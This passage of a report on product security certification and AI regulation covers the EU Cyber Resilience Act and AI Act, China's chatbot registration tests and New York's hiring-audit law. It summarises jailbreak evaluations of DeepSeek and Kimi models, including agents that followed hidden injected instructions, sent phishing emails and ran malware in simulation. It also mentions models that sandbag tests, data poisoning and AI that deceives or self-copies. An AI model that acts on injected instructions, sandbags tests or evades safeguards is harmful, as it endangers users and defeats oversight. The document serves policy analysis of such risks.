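Stricter evaluation is barely associated with fewer flaws. The correlations for the overall level and for test coverage are too small to distinguish from chance, and the others are detectable only because the sample includes thousands of certificates. The relationship with severity is clearer but still modest. A correlation of −0.28 means the overall level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by severity. Average severity can be calculated only for products with a known flaw, and the reported significance levels imply that there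 were about 200 of them.

The evaluations probably did not cause even this difference. A small device that does one job can reach a high level more easily than an operating system can, and it also has less for an attacker to exploit. The two rows on version control give another reason for doubt. Good version records should do little to prevent severe flaws, yet they are as strongly related to severity as the evaluator's search for vulnerabilities is. This is probably because the EALs bundle these requirements, so a product that meets a strict version of one usually meets strict versions of the rest. The data therefore can't show which part of an evaluation helps, if any does.

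As with Emerson's controllers, the flaw counts also depend on how hard people have looked. A popular firewall attracts more researchers than an obscure one with the same certificate. Every product in the study had a certificate, so the results do not show whether certified products are better than uncertified ones. The most common kinds of flaw were much the same as in open-source software, with buffer overflows at the top.

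The study also leaves out smartcards. Their makers rarely report flaws through the public database, and the software found only two distinct vulnerabilities in all of them, one of which was Infineon's faulty key generator. Smartcards account for 72% of active certificates at EAL4 and above. The products that evaluators attack hardest are therefore mostly missing from the data, and the correlations describe the milder evaluations of firewalls, operating systems and other ordinary products.

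## European product law for control equipment and for AI

A manufacturer could sell a controller without any of these certificates unless a customer insisted on one. From 11 December 2027, new controllers on the EU market will have to meet the security requirements of the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The EU's AI Act, also passed in 2024, applies the same legal method to AI systems with sensitive uses. Most of the duties in both laws have not yet taken effect, so we can judge their design but not yet how well they work.

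### The legal method

The EU has regulated products such as toys and machinery in this way since the 1980s. The law contains only short, general "essential requirements". The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires "appropriate control mechanisms" against unauthorised access. Standards organisations then write the technical details at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show by other means that its product complies.

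The manufacturer usually assesses the product itself, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For some products, it must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out assessments. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as it would a laboratory under the Common Criteria.

Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the file, test the product and order it off the market. Both laws let them act against a product that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, so legislators evidently did not think that conformity guaranteed safety.

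Buyers may well take the CE mark for a seal of approval, because it looks like one. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the mark includes a notified body's number only if that body approved the manufacturer's whole quality system. A product that a notified body examined directly gets the same mark, without a number, as one that only its manufacturer examined, and the buyer has to read the declaration of conformity to tell them apart. The AI Act is better on this point, since it requires the number whenever a notified body did the assessment.

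### Which control products need an outside assessor

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers may assess a product themselves unless its core function is that of a product listed as "important" or "critical".

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | Not listed | The manufacturer |
| Operating system, network switch | Important, class I | The manufacturer if it follows suitable standards in full, otherwise a notified body |
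| Firewall, intrusion detection system | Important, class II | A notified body, or a certifier under an EU scheme |
| Smart meter gateway, smartcard | Critical | As for a firewall, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

The Commission's original 2022 proposal listed PLCs and would have required an outside assessment for those intended for essential services such as electricity. Legislators dropped PLCs from the list during the negotiations.

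As a result, the firewall in front of a controller needs an outside assessor, but the controller does not. This arrangement fits how owners already protect their plants, and a bad firewall can expose hundreds of devices at once. But it repeats the weakness of the walled garden, where the devices inside get less scrutiny than the wall. A product also does not become listed because it contains a listed component. VxWorks is an important product because it is an operating system, but a PLC that contains VxWorks is still unlisted.

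The Commission can add categories later. One criterion is whether a product could damage many other products or endanger people's health and safety through direct manipulation, and one could easily argue that a PLC in a chemical plant meets it.

A notified body that examines a product reads the technical file, inspects samples of critical parts and carries out "appropriate examinations and tests". This procedure improves on the voluntary schemes in a few ways. The manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once, and a body that refuses a certificate has to tell the others, so it is harder to shop around after a failure. The body also has to follow changes in the state of the art and audit how the manufacturer handles flaws. However, it may publish its report only if the manufacturer agrees, so buyers will have as much trouble judging the quality of its work as they had with Common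 Criteria laboratories.

### What a controller will have to do

The essential requirements cover most of what Forescout found missing, including protection of "commands, programs and configuration" against unauthorised changes.

| Problem in existing controllers | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication of commands | Access control and protection of commands | The manufacturer can argue that a requirement does not apply |
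| Insecure option switched on by default | A secure default configuration | The customer can still choose the insecure option |
| Known flaws at the time of sale | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Whether a flaw is exploitable in practice |
| Flaws fixed without explanation | A public description of each fixed flaw | Flaws that have no fix yet |
| Flaws in another company's software inside the product | An inventory of components, and handling of flaws in them | The manufacturer need not give buyers the inventory |
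| Certificate for only part of a product | A declaration for the product as a whole | How thoroughly anyone tested each part |

The first row matters most because the detailed requirements apply "where applicable", based on a risk assessment that the manufacturer writes. A manufacturer could state that its controller is meant for an isolated network and conclude that it needs no login. Peterson suspected that ISASecure's level 1 rested on the same assumption.

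The law makes this harder to get away with than a voluntary scheme did. The manufacturer has to justify each omission in the technical file and consider foreseeable use as well as intended use. Rodda and Mavroudis found tens of thousands of OT devices on the public internet, so no manufacturer can now plausibly say that it didn't foresee such connections. Authorities can request the technical file, but buyers don't see it. Buyers get the instructions, which must describe the security environment the manufacturer assumed and any foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks.

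Manufacturers will also find it harder to deny that a missing protection is a vulnerability. The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a weakness counts even if nobody has assigned it a CVE. But a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it "under practical operational conditions", and a manufacturer could again argue that the customer's firewall prevents that.

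Security updates must be free, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers must provide them for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The period should reflect how long customers will use the product, so five years looks too short for a controller that lasts 15. But manufacturers may consider the support periods of competing products, so if every company in a market offers short support, each can cite the others to justify its own.

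Manufacturers test their own products under this law, which requires the tests to be "effective and regular" but doesn't say how hard the tester must try to break in. For PLCs, that will depend largely on the standards written to support the law. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first came out on 18 November 2026 and that over 30 more are in preparation. That standard sets out general principles for all kinds of product, and standards for particular products will follow. The European version of IEC 62443-4-2 is due in August 2027, four months before manufacturers need it. Publication alone does not create a presumption that products meeting a standard comply with the law.

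### Old equipment and the duty to report attacks

Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the essential requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. In July 2026, the European Commission announced non-binding guidance on what counts as a substantial modification (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Controllers last so long that plants will be running exempt ones into the 2040s. The law also exempts spare parts built to the same specifications as the identical parts they replace.

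EU product law normally treats each unit as a separate sale, so a manufacturer can't keep selling new units of an insecure 2009 design just because it sold the first one before the deadline. This rule could improve controller security more than any certificate has, because a buyer like Peterson's client would at least have legal support.

One duty already covers both old and new products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw or within a month for an incident. These deadlines would not have sped up the advisories on Forescout's findings,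 because nobody was known to be attacking those flaws.

### Who assesses a high-risk AI system

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first is AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product, if another EU law already requires an outside assessment of that product. The second is AI used in the areas listed in an annex to the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

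For the products, the assessment under the other law also covers the AI. For the listed uses, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) does the assessment itself in every category except biometrics. A biometrics provider can do so if it has fully followed harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise it needs a notified body.

So an AI system that shuts down a pump before a water main bursts needs no outside assessor, and neither does the PLC that carries out its command. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and clarified which systems count as safety components. AI that only optimises performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. If an AI system adjusts set points to save electricity, the provider makes the initial decision about whether a bad set point could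 hurt anyone. A provider can also conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because, for example, it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

The Omnibus took machinery out of the first group. The Commission must instead add requirements for AI to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by August 2028. Those rules will cover robot arms on assembly lines.

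### What the two kinds of assessment involve

In the provider's own assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The documentation must include test reports, but no outsider has to read them before the system goes on sale.

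A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must either ask for more or carry out suitable tests itself. It can access the training data if the assessment requires it. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers set by training), only after trying all other reasonable means and finding them insufficient. Its certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, and can be renewed after a reassessment.

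This gives the assessor much of what Wetzels and colleagues found missing in controller assessments, namely documentation and a right to run its own tests. The restriction on access to the model may matter less than it seems, since an assessor can learn a lot by attacking a system from outside. It would matter more if the assessor suspected that the model behaved differently during testing.

The CE mark on a hiring system means that the provider has taken legal responsibility for the system and claims to have the required documents. It is not evidence that anyone outside the company has tested the system. The instructions are more useful to an employer buying the system, because they must include its accuracy and how the provider measured it.

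Many providers will build their systems on a general-purpose model from another company. They may not know how that company trained the model, which puts them in a similar position to a controller manufacturer that buys its operating system. The Omnibus requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, its original provider must hand over documentation and describe known failures. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may use its system that way.

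### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but it sets no figures. A provider that declares 80% accuracy may comply if 80% is appropriate for the system's purpose, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

The provider measures accuracy through functional testing, by running the system on ordinary cases and counting the errors. The cybersecurity duty requires more, because the system must also resist attempts to change its outputs or behaviour. The Act lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model go wrong. A face recognition system could identify 99% of ordinary photographs correctly and still fail whenever someone wears specially patterned glasses, and a tester would find this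 failure only by trying such attacks. Like IEC 62443, the Act doesn't specify how much effort the tester should put into them.

A high-risk AI system that is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as long as its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection. This saves companies from doing the same work twice. But the essential requirements were written for ordinary hardware and software, and they don't mention poisoned data or deceptive inputs. Under the AI Act's preamble, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider these attacks. An assessor who worked only from the list of requirements could check the login and the updates without testing whether the model can be fooled.

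### Changes after the assessment

AI providers may change their systems even more often than Siemens updated its certified controllers. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment.

If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not require a new assessment. For example, if a bank's credit-scoring system retrains every month on new loans, the provider can avoid twelve assessments a year by describing the retraining in the original file, with limits on how far accuracy may fall. Replacing the underlying model with a quite different one would probably require a new assessment.

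This is more practical than the Common Criteria's treatment of patches, but it gives the provider a reason to describe planned changes as broadly as possible. A notified body could object to a vague description, but under internal control the provider writes the plan and decides whether a later change falls within it.

### Delays to the AI rules

The AI Act does not yet require an assessment of any high-risk system. Its rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

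One standard, EN 18286 on quality management for high-risk AI, has since arrived. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that follows it can be presumed to meet the legal requirements for how its organisation works, but not those for its AI system's accuracy or resistance to attack, for which the Commission has requested separate standards. This recalls Anderson and Fuloria's complaint that certification too often grades the process rather than the product, although the process standard may have come first just because it was easier to write.

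Companies send many of the experts on the committees that draft these standards, much as lock makers shaped the lock standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November to make the drafting more transparent.

The Omnibus's emergency measures suggest a shortage of notified bodies for AI, though it does not say how many countries have designated. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in them if their existing designation shows the necessary competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The shortage would have been worse if all the listed uses needed a notified body.

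European law treats old AI systems more generously than old controllers. If a provider puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant improvements, though competition will probably force most of them to keep updating their products.

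### The most capable models

Frontier models come under a separate part of the AI Act, which requires no certificate, CE mark or conformity assessment before release. This part covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

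The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a code of practice gives no presumption of conformity, though providers can show how they meet their duties by relying on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

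The code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Evaluators must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse it. They should also allow for the possibility that the model deliberately performs badly in a test, and they must test how well its safeguards withstand attack. As written, these requirements are much more demanding than the functional tests that controllers passed.

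The provider does most of this work, but independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. This exception resembles the reuse of chip evaluations under the Common Criteria and has the same weakness. The second is for a provider that looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any, for example after a public call open for 20 working days. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

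That exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a provider could make it more likely to apply by offering evaluators poor terms. To prevent this, the code requires providers to give evaluators adequate access, information and time. It also forbids providers to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

The provider sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The office doesn't have to approve it. The public gets a summary at most. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

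Even the companies that signed the code need help interpreting parts of it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to one of the code's ten safety and security commitments, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes four jobs (overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works) and includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. This structure could stop a product team from approving its own safety work, but it could also become a well-documented process that provides little evidence about the product.

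None of this gives a developer a certificate to show customers. But the developer can advertise that it has signed the code, much as manufacturers advertised controllers "based on" IEC 62443. A signature is a promise about how the company will behave, and no assessor has to confirm it before the company advertises it.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its public interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

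The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, and must publish its decisions on those promises and on violations. The AI Act's rules on models include no similar power of inspection, and many of the companies concerned do most of their work in the United States anyway.

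These powers could give the EU much better evidence than a certificate. An evaluation after release can focus on a specific concern, and the government paying for it has no reason to please the developer. But the office has to choose which models to examine, and by then people are already using them. If a model can help someone build a weapon, an evaluation three months after release may be too late, particularly if anyone can download a copy.

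### The case for self-declaration

The EU relies heavily on companies to assess themselves. There are good reasons for this, though it may seem strange after the record of controllers. An outside evaluation can take so long that an AI provider has replaced the product by the time the assessor finishes. Competent assessors are scarce, and they can do more good if they concentrate on the most dangerous products. The provider also knows its system better than any outsider.

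Notified bodies also have an uneven record, and an outside assessor helps only if the law makes it examine the product. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. It held that the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had no general duty to examine the implants or make unannounced visits, though it had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices.

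A company that signs a declaration also takes responsibility for it. The maximum fine for violating the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a manufacturer cares only about the fine and would have to spend €3 million on a secure protocol. If the maximum is €15 million, complying saves money only if the chance of getting the full fine is above 20%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €250 million, and a chance above 1.2% is enough. The threat of a fine should therefore give large manufacturers a much stronger reason to comply, as long as authorities are willing to impose large fines.

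Victims may also be able to sue under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules let people claim for injuries and damage to their own property, but not for damage to property used only for business. The operator of a factory that stops for a week would have to rely on its contract with the manufacturer.

The main argument against self-declaration is that the makers of controllers already knew about many of their products' flaws, so asking them to examine the products again would have revealed little. They lacked a reason to fix the flaws or tell customers about them, and a declaration gives them one only if somebody might check it.

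So self-declaration depends on market surveillance. Neither law sets a minimum number of products that authorities must test. An authority that only reads technical files will find missing documents but may miss a login that anyone can bypass. Few authorities will spend as long on a single product as Forescout did unless they have a reason to suspect it. Outside researchers could give them that reason, as they did for controllers. With self-declaration, the first serious attack on a product may come from a researcher or a criminal after customers have installed it.

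In two cases, an AI provider neither assesses its own system nor chooses the assessor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a public authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. Under the Digital Omnibus, if a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away if the body does it badly. The provider still pays, but it can't reward a lenient assessor with more business. This is close to what critics of the Common Criteria wanted, but it will apply to very few systems, mainly biometric ones, because the other listed uses don't require an outside assessment.

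## Mandatory AI tests already in force: China's registration and New York City's bias audits

China and New York City have both required AI tests since 2023, whereas the EU does not yet require an assessment of any high-risk AI system. China's tests apply to chatbots and other AI services for the public, and New York's apply to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote.

### How a company registers an AI service in China

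In July 2023, seven Chinese government agencies jointly issued rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. A company must assess and register any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots. The rules don't explain how to do the assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) explained how in a document in early 2024.

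TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lets the company offering the service do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the company builds on another company's model, that model must already be registered. The company marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and submits the report with its evidence when it registers. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the work sign the report.

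This is a self-declaration, but the government receives the test results, which it does not under the EU's internal control. Officials can use the same document to judge a service, but it doesn't require them to repeat the tests. A company can report that it meets only some of the requirements if it explains why and describes its plans. The document does not specify whether officials should register such a service.

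### The question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025 and kept the main pass marks. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business were among the many organisations that drafted it. The provider prepares three banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Sample | Pass mark |
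|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes it, which makes the test stricter than a test of the finished service.

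But 90% is an average over very different risks. The 17 risks concerning political content and discrimination each need at least 50 questions, while the other 14, which include endangering someone's health and invading their privacy, need only 20 each. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum 20 on each of those 14 risks, a model could answer all 180 questions about nine of them badly and still do well on 91% of the bank.

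Providers also write their own questions, and may unintentionally favour ones that suit their models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on the tests CAISI had fixed in advance.

Neither Chinese document requires the question banks to contain jailbreaks. The 2025 standard calls for providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but an assessor checks this by reading the provider's monitoring plans and logs. ISASecure's assessors check robustness tests in much the same way.

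### What a 90% pass rate implies about attacks

If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions get acceptable answers, the rate for the whole bank is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. But that rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because attackers choose their own questions.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of ordinary questions and to 86% of questions that come with a jailbreak. Its provider is fairly conscientious and includes 100 jailbreaks in a bank of 2,000 questions. On average, the model would give 38 unsafe answers to the 1,900 ordinary questions and 86 to the jailbreaks, or 124 in total. It would answer 93.8% of the bank safely and pass comfortably, but an attacker who always used a jailbreak would succeed 86% of the time.

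Even if every jailbreak worked, the model would still score 93.1%. To learn how well the model resists attacks, a regulator would have to see the jailbreak results separately and set a pass mark for them.

### DeepSeek's own figures

The 86% comes from a real reasoning model, R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a frank safety report. DeepSeek's researchers wrote 560 questions in Chinese and translated them into English. They combined questions from this set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232, and had an OpenAI model judge the answers.

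| System | Unsafe answers, ordinary questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

V3 is an earlier DeepSeek model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The filter checks the user's message for suspicious keywords and has V3 review any conversation it flags. The filter greatly changed R1's responses, mostly by refusing requests. But it is part of DeepSeek's online service, so people who download R1 have to build their own, as DeepSeek advises.

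Without the filter, R1 would have fallen short of a 90% pass mark on these questions. The registration test uses other questions and a different list of risks, so this doesn't show that R1 failed it. The filter's results also come from DeepSeek itself, and an outsider trying to defeat the filter might succeed more often than a fixed collection of jailbreaks.

### Outside tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

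CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email. An attacker can hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded models rather than DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore leave out DeepSeek's filter, while those for the American models that can't be downloaded may include their makers' safeguards. CAISI does not say whether the versions it tested matched any that DeepSeek had assessed for registration, and, as with Emerson's controllers, a shared product name isn't enough to show that a test missed something.

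CAISI also works for a rival government. The US Commerce Secretary presented its results as proof that "American AI dominates", and CAISI ran the evaluation in response to a presidential plan that called for research on Chinese models. Some of the behaviour CAISI counted as a fault is close to what Chinese regulators want. For example, it criticised DeepSeek's models for repeating four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

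Rivalry probably doesn't explain the jailbreak result, because DeepSeek's own figure for R1 was nearly as bad. Researchers outside government have found similar results. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that the models handle direct harmful requests well but are vulnerable to jailbreaks, as one would expect if developers prepared for a test made of direct questions. The same study found that a DeepSeek model that handles both images and text looked safe partly because its abilities were limited, so a more capable version might be more dangerous. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts.

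Newer models have not done much better. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A jailbreak published for the previous model still worked, so a check against known attacks could have caught that weakness.

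In July 2026, a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The evaluators had switched off the American closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results can't be used to compare those safeguards with Kimi K3's.

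Chinese evaluators have found problems too. In July 2025, CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably did worse. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so customers can't use them to choose a model.

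### What China's test is for

The list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "socialist core values", for example by inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the national image. The rest covers discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services such as medical advice.

The 2024 document also tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this warning is in the general provisions chapter, and no question bank has to cover it. The 2025 standard drops that chapter. Its list still has a catch-all entry for content that other laws prohibit. A provider could put questions about weapons there, but the standard doesn't require any.

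Like the Achilles certificate, China's required test mainly covers something other than what the jailbreak studies measured, so most of the jailbreak results don't show that Chinese providers carried out the test badly.

China's registration process may be fairly effective at its main purpose, keeping models' answers politically acceptable. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, and only minimally in Spanish and Arabic. Preparing the model for Chinese regulators could produce this pattern, but so could training it on Chinese websites, which the government already censors. Separating the two explanations would require comparing versions of a model from before and after its developer prepared it for registration.

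The rules also go beyond testing the model. The 2024 document requires providers to take measures such as suspending service for users who enter prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose these limits. Suspending users could stop an attacker who needs many attempts to find a working jailbreak, but not someone who has downloaded the model. Any certificate for a downloadable model has the same limitation.

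### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex, and for combinations of the two. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further.

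Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 can publish it and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The hope was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers and software companies would want to avoid the embarrassment of having them published.

The law doesn't require any figures on age or disability, or on whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, and would do better on this audit than most serious tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision. A manager could undo or worsen any bias in the tool's choices.

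The auditor may also have trouble getting the necessary data. Most employers rent these tools from software companies, which have no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that typically neither the employer nor its auditor can see the training data or how the tool works inside. Drawing on interviews with people involved in the audits, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that access to data was a recurring difficulty. The rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access.

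Even the simple ratio depends on knowing each applicant's race and sex, which some applicants prefer not to give. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability among the main problems with the law. Both authors work for Eticas, which audits AI and has developed software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject as well as practical experience with it.

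### Employers with no published audit

Many employers have not published even a weak audit, which would at least give applicants a number. About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

We can't tell from these numbers, bad as they look, how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, and it doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

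The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, perhaps on legal advice, because a bad ratio could be used against them in a discrimination case.

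That possibility makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse numbers may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Wurldtech's list of certified controllers had the same weakness, since it included only the products that passed.

The number of audits grew slowly. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who counted 19 in the first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find 44 reports covering 116 audits. The city keeps no central collection, so there may be other reports on company websites that nobody has found.

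Enforcement has done little to clear this up. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city's consumer and worker protection department relies on complaints to find violations. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them have no reason to complain, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The department found one problem at the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same 32.

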